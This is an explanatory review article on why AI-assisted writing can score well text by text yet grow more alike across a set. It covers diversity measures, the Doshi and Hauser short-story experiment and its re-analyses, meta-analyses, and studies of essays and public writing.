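# Why AI-assisted writing can be good one piece at a time and too alike in bulk

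## How can every text in a set be good and the set still be poor?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help people write stories, essays, slogans and lists of ideas, and often write the whole text. Researchers usually judge the quality of the results by asking readers to rate texts one at a time or in pairs, and AI-assisted texts tend to do well. They tend to do worse when researchers gather many texts on the same task and measure how much they differ. In a well-known experiment, for instance, short stories whose writers could draw on AI ideas earned higher ratings but also resembled one another more. This is usually called *homogenization*, which means that a set of texts is more alike than some comparison set, normally human work on the same task. A homogenized set has less *collective diversity*, the degree to which the texts in a set differ from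 one another.

The two findings are compatible because quality is a property of a single text, while collective diversity is a property of a set. Readers also rate novelty one text at a time, judging how fresh a story seems compared with everything they have come across before. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes the diversity of a group as roughly the average rarity of its members, and a member's rarity depends on what else is in the group. If eight people hand in the same story about a lighthouse keeper who gets letters from the future, and eight different readers each see one copy, every reader may find it highly original even though the set contains only one story.

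Suppose set A holds ten stories, each rated 6 out of 10 and each with its own premise. Set B holds ten stories, each rated 7, but eight share one premise and the other two each have their own. If readers compare one story from each set, they prefer the one from B in all hundred possible pairings. But an editor who wants to print one of the sets as an anthology is choosing between ten premises and three, with one of the three repeated in eight stories. The hundred comparisons don't reflect this difference in variety, because no reader saw two stories from the same set.

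### Where the texts and the verdicts come from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rios-Sialer pictures this as a tree in which every token opens a branch and every finished answer is one path. Fifty runs of the same prompt follow fifty paths through the tree, which may or may not lead to different answers. When researchers train a model, they call the model's probability distribution over answers its *policy*.

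Users can adjust how a model draws each token. A higher *temperature* flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and a *top-p* of 0.9 limits the draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Rios-Sialer reports from earlier work that raising the temperature to reduce sameness adds more incoherence than novelty, perhaps because temperature acts on each token separately, while a text's premise depends on many tokens together.

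Developers begin with a *base model*, which they train only to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which includes fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) compares a base model with a finished assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the finished assistant, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

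The preferences come mostly from *pairwise comparisons*. A judge sees two responses to one prompt and says which is better. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight points from "A much better" to "B much better", though developers often boil the mark down to a win or a loss before they train on it. Since people cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. It takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number, *r(x, y)*. In the standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley–Terry model of paired choices, the probability that a judge prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

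σ(*r(x, y*₁*)* − *r(x, y*₂*)*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. The score of a response depends only on the prompt and that response, not on what else the model might have written.

### Three kinds of likeness

People use "homogenization" to mean at least three different things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on variation in model outputs, lists them all.

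One kind of likeness is between the works of different people who use AI help. Their works may converge even though each person has their own purpose and makes their own edits. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examines this possibility in "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want to an AI tool, by comparing the designs of 73 websites.

Repeated samples from one model can also be alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call this intra-model repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from every model they tested, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They also compared answers from different models, and they call likeness between those inter-model homogeneity.

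How much each model repeats itself doesn't determine how varied their combined output is. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, someone who consults both gets two ideas. If two models both spread their answers evenly over the same twenty metaphors, the second adds nothing to the range of the first. Ecologists have the same problem when they measure the diversity of species in neighbouring woods, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) borrows their solution. It reports diversity within each model, diversity between the models' average positions, and the diversity of the whole pool.

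Switching between models helps if each one repeats a different idea, but not if they all repeat the same one, which is why Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not bring true diversity. Results about raw samples also don't carry over directly to people. A novelist who argues with a chatbot for a week probably adds a good deal that the model would not have produced. The results apply better to a thousand students who paste the same essay question into the same assistant, because they are more or less drawing samples.

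### Putting a number on a set

The most readable measure starts from labels. Someone decides which idea each text expresses and works out the share *p* of the set that each idea takes up. The *effective number* of ideas is then the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

Set A has ten shares of 0.1, so *N* is exactly 10. Set B has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its entropy is about 0.64 and *N* is about 1.9. Although Set B has three premises, it is roughly as diverse as a set split evenly between two.

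Schaeffer and colleagues applied this to 750 answers from 15 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. The effective number was 6.23, even though a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and 132 answers offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.86, almost exactly the figure for Set B. They recommend reading the effective number together with the share of the most common idea, since a value near two can mean two equally common ideas or, as in this case, one dominant idea and several rare ones.

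Labelling is slow, and people can disagree about what counts as the same idea, so most studies use *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space, and texts with similar content or style get similar directions. The *embedding similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To describe a set, researchers average the similarity over all pairs of texts (45 pairs for ten stories). Some report distance, which is one minus the similarity.

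It is hard to know what similarity score counts as high. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Most of that similarity comes from sharing a topic, a language and a rough length. Suppose two stories with different premises score 0.70 and two with the same premise score 0.90 (the second figure is invented). Set A has a mean of 0.70. In Set B, 28 of the 45 pairs share a premise, and the mean is 0.82. Set A has five times as many effective premises as Set B, but their means differ by only 0.12, and a researcher who saw only the 0.70 might well think Set A was repetitive. This is why the definition of homogenization needs a comparison set. A similarity score means little without a score for other texts, preferably by people, that answer the same prompt.

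The mean itself may also be a weak measure of diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures against three components of diversity: how many categories a set contains (variety), how evenly the items spread over them (balance), and how far apart the categories lie (disparity). For each component, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures did better on all three components than mean pairwise distance, the one researchers use most. Findings that rest on mean similarity alone therefore deserve a bit of caution, whether they report more diversity or less.

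The *Vendi score*, introduced in Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022), extends the effective number to texts that are partly similar. It is calculated by dividing the table of pairwise similarities by the number of texts, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with score *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar samples. If stories count as identical when they share a premise and as completely dissimilar when they don't, the score reproduces the 10 and the 1.9. But if every two stories had an embedding similarity of 0.70, Set A would score only about 3.2. Vendi scores are therefore better suited to comparing sets under the same embedding model than to counting ideas. A variant of the score puts the 73 websites in *One Tool, One Taste?* at about 12 distinct designs,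 while a count based on design types gives 8 or 6.

Something close to Sets A and B exists in real data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 stories per writing prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the model at each stage of training. The base model's stories had a Vendi score of 6.9. Two fully post-trained versions scored about 2.6, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The match with the invented example is imperfect, because that win rate suggests the base model's stories were much worse, and some of the lost variety may have been in how stories went wrong.

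### When likeness is a loss

Some questions should get the same answer every time, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort prompts into eight types and specify what counts as a meaningful difference for each. For a question with one correct answer, nothing does. For "Name one Spanish-speaking country", different correct answers count. Solutions to a maths problem may differ in method but not in result. Stories have to differ in things like plot, genre and setting, not just vocabulary.

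General-purpose measures don't respect these distinctions very well. Jain and colleagues had people mark 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. Embedding distance tracked the majority verdict with a correlation of roughly 0.8 overall, but of only 0.43 on questions with a single correct answer, presumably because a rewording shifts the embedding and leaves the fact where it was. (With 15 pairs per type, the second figure is a rough one.)

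Fiction and brainstorming clearly suffer when outputs are too alike. People ask for ten ideas because they want different ones, so an idea that repeats another is nearly worthless to them, however well it reads. In factual work, the same variety would be error, or what researchers call hallucination. Many requests need consistent facts and varied suggestions at once. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain, where the facts about doses and drug interactions should be the same every time, but the treatments offered should cover a wide range.

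## What did the short-story experiment find?

The best-known experiment on this trade-off comes from Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They recruited people in the United Kingdom who were not professional writers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for readers aged roughly 15 to 24, and was randomly assigned one of three settings (the open seas, the jungle or a different planet) and one of three conditions. In the human-only condition, 95 people wrote without help. Another 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and 98 could request up to five. The total of 293 excludes three people in the human-only group who admitted using AI.

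Each click asked GPT-4 for a three-sentence plot summary of an adventure in the writer's setting. The writer could read the idea but could not paste it into the story, change the request or reply to the model. Clicking was optional, but 82 of the 100 writers allowed one idea and 93 of the 98 allowed up to five clicked at least once. Those allowed five asked for 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser compared whole conditions, including the writers who never clicked, which keeps the comparison fair because people who choose to ask for help may differ from people who don't.

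Another 600 people read six stories each, two from every setting, and scored them on nine-point scales. About twelve people read each story. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare the story seemed. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to turn it into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. The evaluators gave these ratings before they learned anything about AI help, and they weren't very good at detecting it. When Doshi and Hauser later asked how much AI had contributed to each story, the average guess was 42% for human-only stories and 47% to 49% for the others.

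| Average per condition | Human only | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1 to 9) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness (1 to 9) | 5.02 | 5.21 | 5.48 |
| Similarity to the rest of the condition (0 to 100) | 89.96 | 90.83 | 90.68 |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0 to 100) | 82.85 | 87.14 | 86.96 |

### Gains for individual writers

Access to one AI idea raised the average novelty rating by 5.4% and the average usefulness rating by 3.7%. Access to up to five ideas raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. These gains are relative to the human-only average, so even the largest is less than half a point on a nine-point scale. Evaluators also enjoyed the stories from the AI conditions more and found more plot twists in them. With up to five ideas, they thought the stories were better written and less boring, but not funnier. The writers don't seem to have noticed these differences, since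 they rated their own stories about the same in all three conditions.

Most of the benefit went to writers with low scores on the divergent association task, which everyone took before writing. The task asks for ten words that differ from one another as much as possible and scores them by the distances between their embeddings. High scorers wrote well-liked stories in every condition, and AI ideas made little difference to them. For low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7%, usefulness by 11.5% and the rating for how well written the story was by up to 26.6%, which brought them level with the high scorers. The levelling was less clear with only one idea, which raised novelty by about the same number of points whatever the writer's score.

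### How much more alike the stories were

Doshi and Hauser used OpenAI's embeddings to measure how alike the stories were. For each story, they averaged the embeddings of all the other stories in its condition, took the cosine between the story's embedding and that average (the *centroid*), and multiplied it by 100. Human-only stories scored 89.96 on average. Stories scored 0.871 points higher in the one-idea condition and 0.718 points higher in the five-idea condition, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The scores are high partly because averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each story, so a story usually has a higher cosine with the average of many stories than with any single one.

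Doshi and Hauser compared the two increases with the range of the human-only scores, which spanned 8.10 points from lowest to highest. The increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Many people have since quoted these figures as if the stories had become 10.7% more alike. The mistake goes back at least to the University of Exeter's press release, *AI found to boost individual creativity*, which announced a "10.7% increase in similarity". Wan and Kalman (2025) also make it in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, where they describe the similarity scores as rising by 10.7% and 8.9%. The increases are 1.0% and 0.8% when calculated as a share of the human-only average, which is how Doshi and Hauser calculated the gains in novelty.

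It's better to compare the increase with the standard deviation, which measures how much human-only stories usually vary around their average score, than with the span or the average. The span depends on just two stories, the most typical and the least typical, and it tends to grow as more people take part. Comparing the increase with the average makes the effect look trivial, because most of that average comes from the shared task. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, put the one-idea increase at 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story in the one-idea condition was more typical of its group than about 71% of human-only stories were of theirs. This is a moderate shift, which someone who read a handful of stories from each group would probably miss.

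The likely cause is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. Doshi and Hauser compared every story with an AI idea. They used the first idea the writer had received or, for writers who had received none, a random one that GPT-4 had produced for someone else with the same setting. Similarity to the idea averaged 82.85 in the human-only condition and was 4.29 and 4.11 points higher in the two AI conditions, increases of 5.2% and 5.0% over the human-only average. The 23 writers who could have asked for an idea but didn't averaged 82.89, almost the same as the human-only group. This fits the explanation that reading the idea made the difference, although the group was small and self-selected.

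Anchoring makes stories alike only if the ideas are also alike, and they seem to have been. Wan and Kalman sent GPT-4 the request for a story set on a different planet 30 times, and the ideas it returned had a mean pairwise similarity of 90.99. The mean was 82.93 for ideas they generated in the voices of different invented characters.

Some of the stories Doshi and Hauser printed suggest what the convergence looked like. In one from the one-idea condition, a crew hunting for treasure in the Indian Ocean learns the meaning of friendship. In one from the five-idea condition, a girl hunting for a lost city in the jungle finds that the real treasure was the friends she made on the way. The two stories have different writers and settings, and both earned middling ratings. But the five-idea story rated highest on both novelty and usefulness is about a woman alone in a jungle who can't tell how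 much of it her headset is generating. These examples are only anecdotes, because Doshi and Hauser chose the printed stories by rating and did not count how often a plot recurred.

### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser see a parallel with a *social dilemma*, in which people who each do what is best for themselves leave the group worse off. If writers find that AI ideas earn them better ratings, they have a reason to use AI more, and the more of them do so, the less variety there will be. Hauser called it a "classic social dilemma" in *Research shows AI can boost creativity for some but at a cost*, a report on The Public's Radio.

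In a classic case such as overfishing, each boat gains by catching more whatever the other boats do, yet every boat ends up with less than if they had all caught less. The experiment only partly supports the idea that each writer likewise gains by using AI whatever other writers do. Low scorers on the word task did gain from AI ideas, but high scorers had little reason to want them. Doshi and Hauser also did not pay anyone for writing a better story, so the experiment can't show how writers respond to that reward. And the evaluators read a mixture of stories from all three conditions, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if every writer used the same source of ideas. Readers might then get tired of recurring ideas such as lost cities, and the gain in novelty might shrink or disappear.

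The second half fits less well. The average rating was higher in the AI conditions than in the human-only condition, so writers as a group did better on the only benefit the experiment measured. The loss of variety falls mostly on readers, which economists would call an externality, a harm that one person's choice causes someone else. It becomes a dilemma for the writers only if similarity hurts them too, for instance because publishers won't buy stories too much like ones they already have.

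But if similarity hurts writers, they have a reason to avoid it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies a game in which producers earn less from a type of content when more of their competitors make it. In an invented example, two writers each choose between a popular plot worth 10 and an odd plot worth 4, and they split the value if they choose the same one. Both will choose the popular plot, since half of 10 is more than 4, although they would earn 14 between them by choosing differently. If the odd plot were worth 6, one of them would switch to it. Raghavan proves more generally that stronger competition makes producers more varied, but still less varied than would be best overall. The proofs make the simplifying assumption that people who use the same AI tool can't change the order in which it ranks possible answers.

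There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) found that paying people for originality made their AI-assisted product pitches more varied, though still less varied than pitches people wrote alone. The social-dilemma argument therefore works best as a prediction about markets where writers gain more from AI help than they lose by resembling everyone else. The short-story experiment measured the gain but not how much writers would lose through that resemblance.

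### The same stories under other embeddings

All of this assumes that the stories became more alike, and the evidence for that comes from a single embedding model. Doshi and Hauser put their data in a public archive, so Liu and Shu could encode the 293 stories again with three other models. Two of these, mpnet and BGE, were trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The third, DeBERTa, was not, and Liu and Shu consider models of its kind unsuitable for measuring similarity. With the raw embeddings, the one-idea effect appeared under all three models, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on Doshi and Hauser's measure and 0.58 to 1.03 on mean pairwise similarity.

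Researchers often adjust embeddings before comparing them because embeddings tend to crowd together in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. Under DeBERTa, for example, two random comments from the political forums that Liu and Shu studied have an average cosine of 0.924. The usual adjustment is to subtract the collection's average embedding from each text's embedding (*centering*), then rescale each result to a length of one (*renormalizing*). When Liu and Shu did both, the effect changed sign under every model, to −0.39 standard deviations with BGE, −0.30 with DeBERTa and −0.23 with mpnet. The stories from the one-idea condition now appeared *more* varied than the human-only ones.

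An example with invented distances shows how this can happen. Each story is a point in space, and the average of all the stories lies nearer to the AI-assisted group because 198 of the 293 stories come from the AI conditions. The middle of the AI-assisted group is 1 unit from this overall average, and the middle of the human-only group is 2 units from it on the opposite side. Each AI-assisted story lies 3 units from the middle of its group, and each human-only story lies 4 units from the middle of its own. Each story lies in a different direction from its group's middle, at right angles to the directions of all the others, which is possible because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

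1. Before any adjustment, two AI-assisted stories are about 4.2 units apart and two human-only stories about 5.7. The AI-assisted stories are more alike, as in the real data.
2. Centering shifts every point by the same amount, so the distances between stories don't change. Each story now corresponds to an arrow that starts at the overall average. The arrows of the AI-assisted stories are shorter, about 3.2 units against 4.5, because those stories lie closer to the average.
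3. Renormalizing makes all the arrows equally long. This discards the fact that the AI-assisted stories were close to the average, and keeps only the directions in which they differed from it.
4. The cosine between two arrows now depends on what share of each arrow is common to its group. For human-only stories the common part is 2 units and the individual part is 4, so the cosine is 2²/(2² + 4²) = 0.20. For AI-assisted stories it is 1²/(1² + 3²) = 0.10. The human-only stories now look more alike, although no story has moved relative to any other.

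The outcome even depends on how many people wrote in each condition, though adding people to one group shouldn't change a measure of how alike the other group's stories are. If two thirds of the stories had been human-only, the overall average would lie 1 unit from the middle of that group and 2 units from the middle of the AI-assisted group. With the same distances between stories, the cosines would then be about 0.06 for the human-only group and 0.31 for the AI-assisted group, so the AI-assisted stories would again appear more alike.

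The real stories fit this account. Liu and Shu found that after centering, the arrows of the AI-assisted stories were shorter by 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations. They then measured the squared distance from each story to the centroid of the other stories in its condition, which needs no renormalizing and isn't affected by centering. The homogenization reappeared under all three models, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. The reversal is therefore an artefact of the adjustment and doesn't count against Doshi and Hauser's finding.

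Length is a more serious complication. The AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, and some embedding models give longer texts higher similarities regardless of content. Liu and Shu show that this can create false trends in studies of online forums. With length controlled for, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.06, so some of the similarity under that model may come from length. The re-analysis makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of OpenAI's embeddings. But it uses the same 293 stories, so it doesn't show whether a new group of writers would converge in the same way.

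### How far the result reaches

A three-sentence idea can supply most of the plot of an eight-sentence story. Doshi and Hauser suggest that the effect might weaken in longer stories, where the writer would have more to work out. They also didn't study professional writers, who may be more willing to ignore a suggestion or develop it in an unexpected way. The ideas came from a 2023-era model, and newer models may offer a wider or narrower range of plots.

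The way writers got help was also unusual. They received ideas and had to write every sentence themselves, whereas many people now ask a chatbot for a full draft, which could make their texts more alike in wording as well as in plot. On the other hand, every writer's ideas came from the same fixed request. The experiment didn't test how much variety would return if people wrote their own prompts and could ask for something else when the first idea was dull.

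## Does the result hold for essays, ideas and everyday writing?

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies that, like Doshi and Hauser's, compared people who worked with generative AI with people who worked alone. The AI-assisted work was more alike, by 0.334 standard deviations according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 61 results. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more typical of its group than about 63% of unaided pieces are of theirs. The matching figure for short stories with one AI idea was 71%, so the best-known result in this field is somewhat larger than usual. The pooled effect remained when the analysis changed, and publication bias, the tendency for null results to go unpublished, did not explain it.

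*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a review of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found a much larger loss of diversity. People who worked with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people who worked alone, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). AI on its own was about as creative as people.

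The diversity figure comes from only six results, though. Two seem to be the two AI conditions of the short-story experiment, which share a comparison group. Another seems to come from a study that compared people's stories with stories that 60 models wrote on their own, which is a different question. De Rooij and Biskjaer had ten times as many results, so their smaller estimate of the effect is probably more accurate.

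Estimates of the gain to individuals vary too. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pools 141 results from 44 studies and puts the gain at 0.54 standard deviations, but warns of possible publication bias. It makes no sense to subtract a loss of 0.33 from a gain of 0.27 or 0.54, because the gain is measured in standard deviations of people's ratings and the loss in standard deviations of similarity scores.

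A pooled average also mixes people who glanced at a suggestion with people who had a model write everything. The individual experiments make it easier to tell these groups apart.

### Essays that a model rewrites

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, trace the question back to two early experiments. In 2023, Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different authors' essays more alike and narrowed their vocabulary and content. In 2024, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but that different people's ideas were more alike, apparently because the model had suggested similar things to everyone. No one could have noticed this similarity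 from their own list alone.

Inoshita and colleagues took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US electoral college and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each one with three different prompts. The first asked the model to improve the essay. The second asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs better. The third let it rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every essay for quality and for five features of its structure. Average quality rose from 2.69 on a six-point scale to between 4.23 and 4.74. The table shows how the variance of the five structure scores changed.

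| Feature | "Improve this" | Specific instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The scores converged most clearly on cohesion. When the prompt only asked for an improvement, the model brought nearly every essay to the same level. The least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. For depth of argument, vague prompts produced a uniform, modest improvement, while specific instructions deepened some essays much more than others. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and isn't built into the technology.

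That conclusion may well be right, but these numbers only partly support it, because the spread of scores doesn't measure collective diversity. Two essays can both score 4 for cohesion and defend opposite views. If every essay in a class becomes well connected, the spread in cohesion narrows, but the class has lost only its badly connected essays. A wider spread in depth means that some arguments go further than others, but they could all support the same conclusion.

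The originality scores are more relevant because GPT-5 rated how far each essay departed from a standard template. The 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05 when the model "improved" them. Some of that drop came from selecting the highest scores, which are partly luck and tend to fall when measured again. The study also involved no live students, who could have argued with the model or rejected half of its changes.

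*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares models' revisions of essays with the writers' own. The 86 essays, written by university students about self-driving cars, come from a collection that predates ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared where the students' and models' revisions moved each essay's embedding.

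The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, into a region that had contained no human essays. Even prompts that asked only for minimal edits or corrected grammar produced sizeable shifts. With the minimal-edit prompt, the models increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which removes much of the first person from an essay. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

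Essays can all change in the same direction without becoming more alike. If every essay moved three units north, the distances between them would stay the same. The set loses variety only if the essays move towards a common point, as the cohesion scores did, with the furthest essays moving the most. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe the revised essays as less diverse, but they rely mainly on two-dimensional plots, which reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and show direction better than spread. They have stronger evidence that three companies' models pushed the writing in the same direction, and that the writers would not have taken it there themselves.

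### Light use and heavy use

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly, mostly to look things up or get advice, and had it write less than 40% of the text. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

In a plot of the embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the unaided essays, while the light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs, which may help explain why people keep relying on AI.

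The results don't show that light use is harmless, because access to the model was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be both more willing to let the model write the essay and more likely to end up neutral. To separate the effect of heavy use from differences between participants, researchers would have to assign people to light or heavy use at random.

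### Where a person makes the most difference

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) did control what people contributed. They split short-story writing into a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person handled each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo handled all of them. In the rest, people filled a single role (planner, writer, reviewer or reviser) and the model did everything else. The chains involved 333 people, and 227 others rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues measured diversity as a story's average embedding distance from the others written for the same prompt in the same condition.

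The chains at the two extremes followed the familiar pattern. All-AI stories scored higher on average than all-human stories for creativity (5.10 against 4.35) but lower for diversity (0.19 against 0.53). Two of the AI chains, which had no contact with each other, both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for losing his daughter.

Putting people in one role restored some of the variety, but the amount depended heavily on which role they had. The final stories had a diversity of 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they reviewed. Reviewers could only comment, and the model made little use of their advice, so their chains ended up about as uniform as the all-AI ones. Average creativity ranged from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers, but the differences among the four mixed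 conditions could be due to chance.

Stories that the model drafted from people's plans were about as diverse as stories that people drafted from the model's plans. After two rounds of AI revision, however, the stories that people had planned lost 0.04 of their diversity, while those that people had drafted lost 0.08. The short-story experiment was close to the second arrangement, since GPT-4 supplied the idea and a person did the writing.

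Li and colleagues suggest that AI revisers keep the main elements of a plot and change the wording. They had another model, Grok 4.6, label the changes made in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrases made up 44% of the labels in the all-AI chains, while people more often dropped an element or turned it into something else. A person's unusual premise can survive this kind of revision better than their unusual sentences can.

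The comparison between planners and revisers is uneven, because each chain had one human planner but two human revisers, who also worked last. Some of the extra variety in human chains also isn't worth having. One participant, asked for a story about an AI becoming conscious, wrote about a young man asleep on a bench, which counts as diversity on an embedding measure. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. All-human chains lost 0.11 of their diversity between draft and final version, and some of that loss probably came from stories returning to the assigned subject.

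Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at a temperature of 0.5, which is below the default, so the exact gap between people and AI may not hold for current systems. The effect of the role seems more likely to last, because a reviewer has little influence over any writer, human or AI, who can ignore the advice.

### Has public writing become more alike?

Experiments can show what AI does to a set of texts, but not whether enough people use it in ways that change what the public reads. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for such a change in more than 880,000 texts. Most were stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, local news articles from the website Patch, or abstracts of computer science papers.

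Sourati and colleagues scored each text on five measures of complexity. Four concern vocabulary: how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same, how unpredictable the words are, what share of the words are distinct, and how many occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically. For every month from January 2018, they calculated how much these scores varied from text to text. Low variance means that people wrote with similar complexity, whatever their topic.

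Their best-known figure, a 21% to 50% drop in variance, comes from a separate test, not from this public record. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 of the stories and 1,000 of the abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed close to the original, but the variance usually fell. It did rise when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. The figure is best read as an estimate of what would happen if everyone had a model polish everything they wrote.

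The evidence from public writing is weaker and more mixed. Among the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT, and afterwards it fell nearly three times as fast. Among the Reddit stories, variance did not drop suddenly at the launch, but it declined more steeply afterwards. Among the news articles, variance dropped sharply at the launch, but changes in the share of AI-written articles did not predict later changes in variance. Such changes did predict variance on Reddit and among the abstracts, though the Reddit test used the previous 20 months to predict each new one, which is a lot for a series of only 83 months. Even where the prediction holds, something else that changed over the same years could have caused both trends.

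Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting makes an author's traits harder to identify. They trained classifiers to guess an author's age group, gender, politics or personality from the original texts. On the rewritten versions, the same classifiers were about six points less accurate on average, and their wrong guesses leaned towards older, male and Democratic authors. This lean is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because classifiers tend to do worse on any text unlike their training data. It fits with what Abdulhai and colleagues saw in the student essays, where the models all changed the writing in the same direction.

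A similar shift appears in professional work. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection tool attributed entirely to AI. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher and put less weight on whether a paper was clear or significant. If more reviewers let AI write their reviews, the field's standards could change without anyone deciding that they should.

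### When text length looks like convergence

Most research on online writing uses embeddings, and text length can distort the results, a problem the experiments largely avoid. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservative users of a political forum on Reddit began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberal users of a sister forum changed much less. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the same 6.06 million comments and found that the result was mostly due to length.

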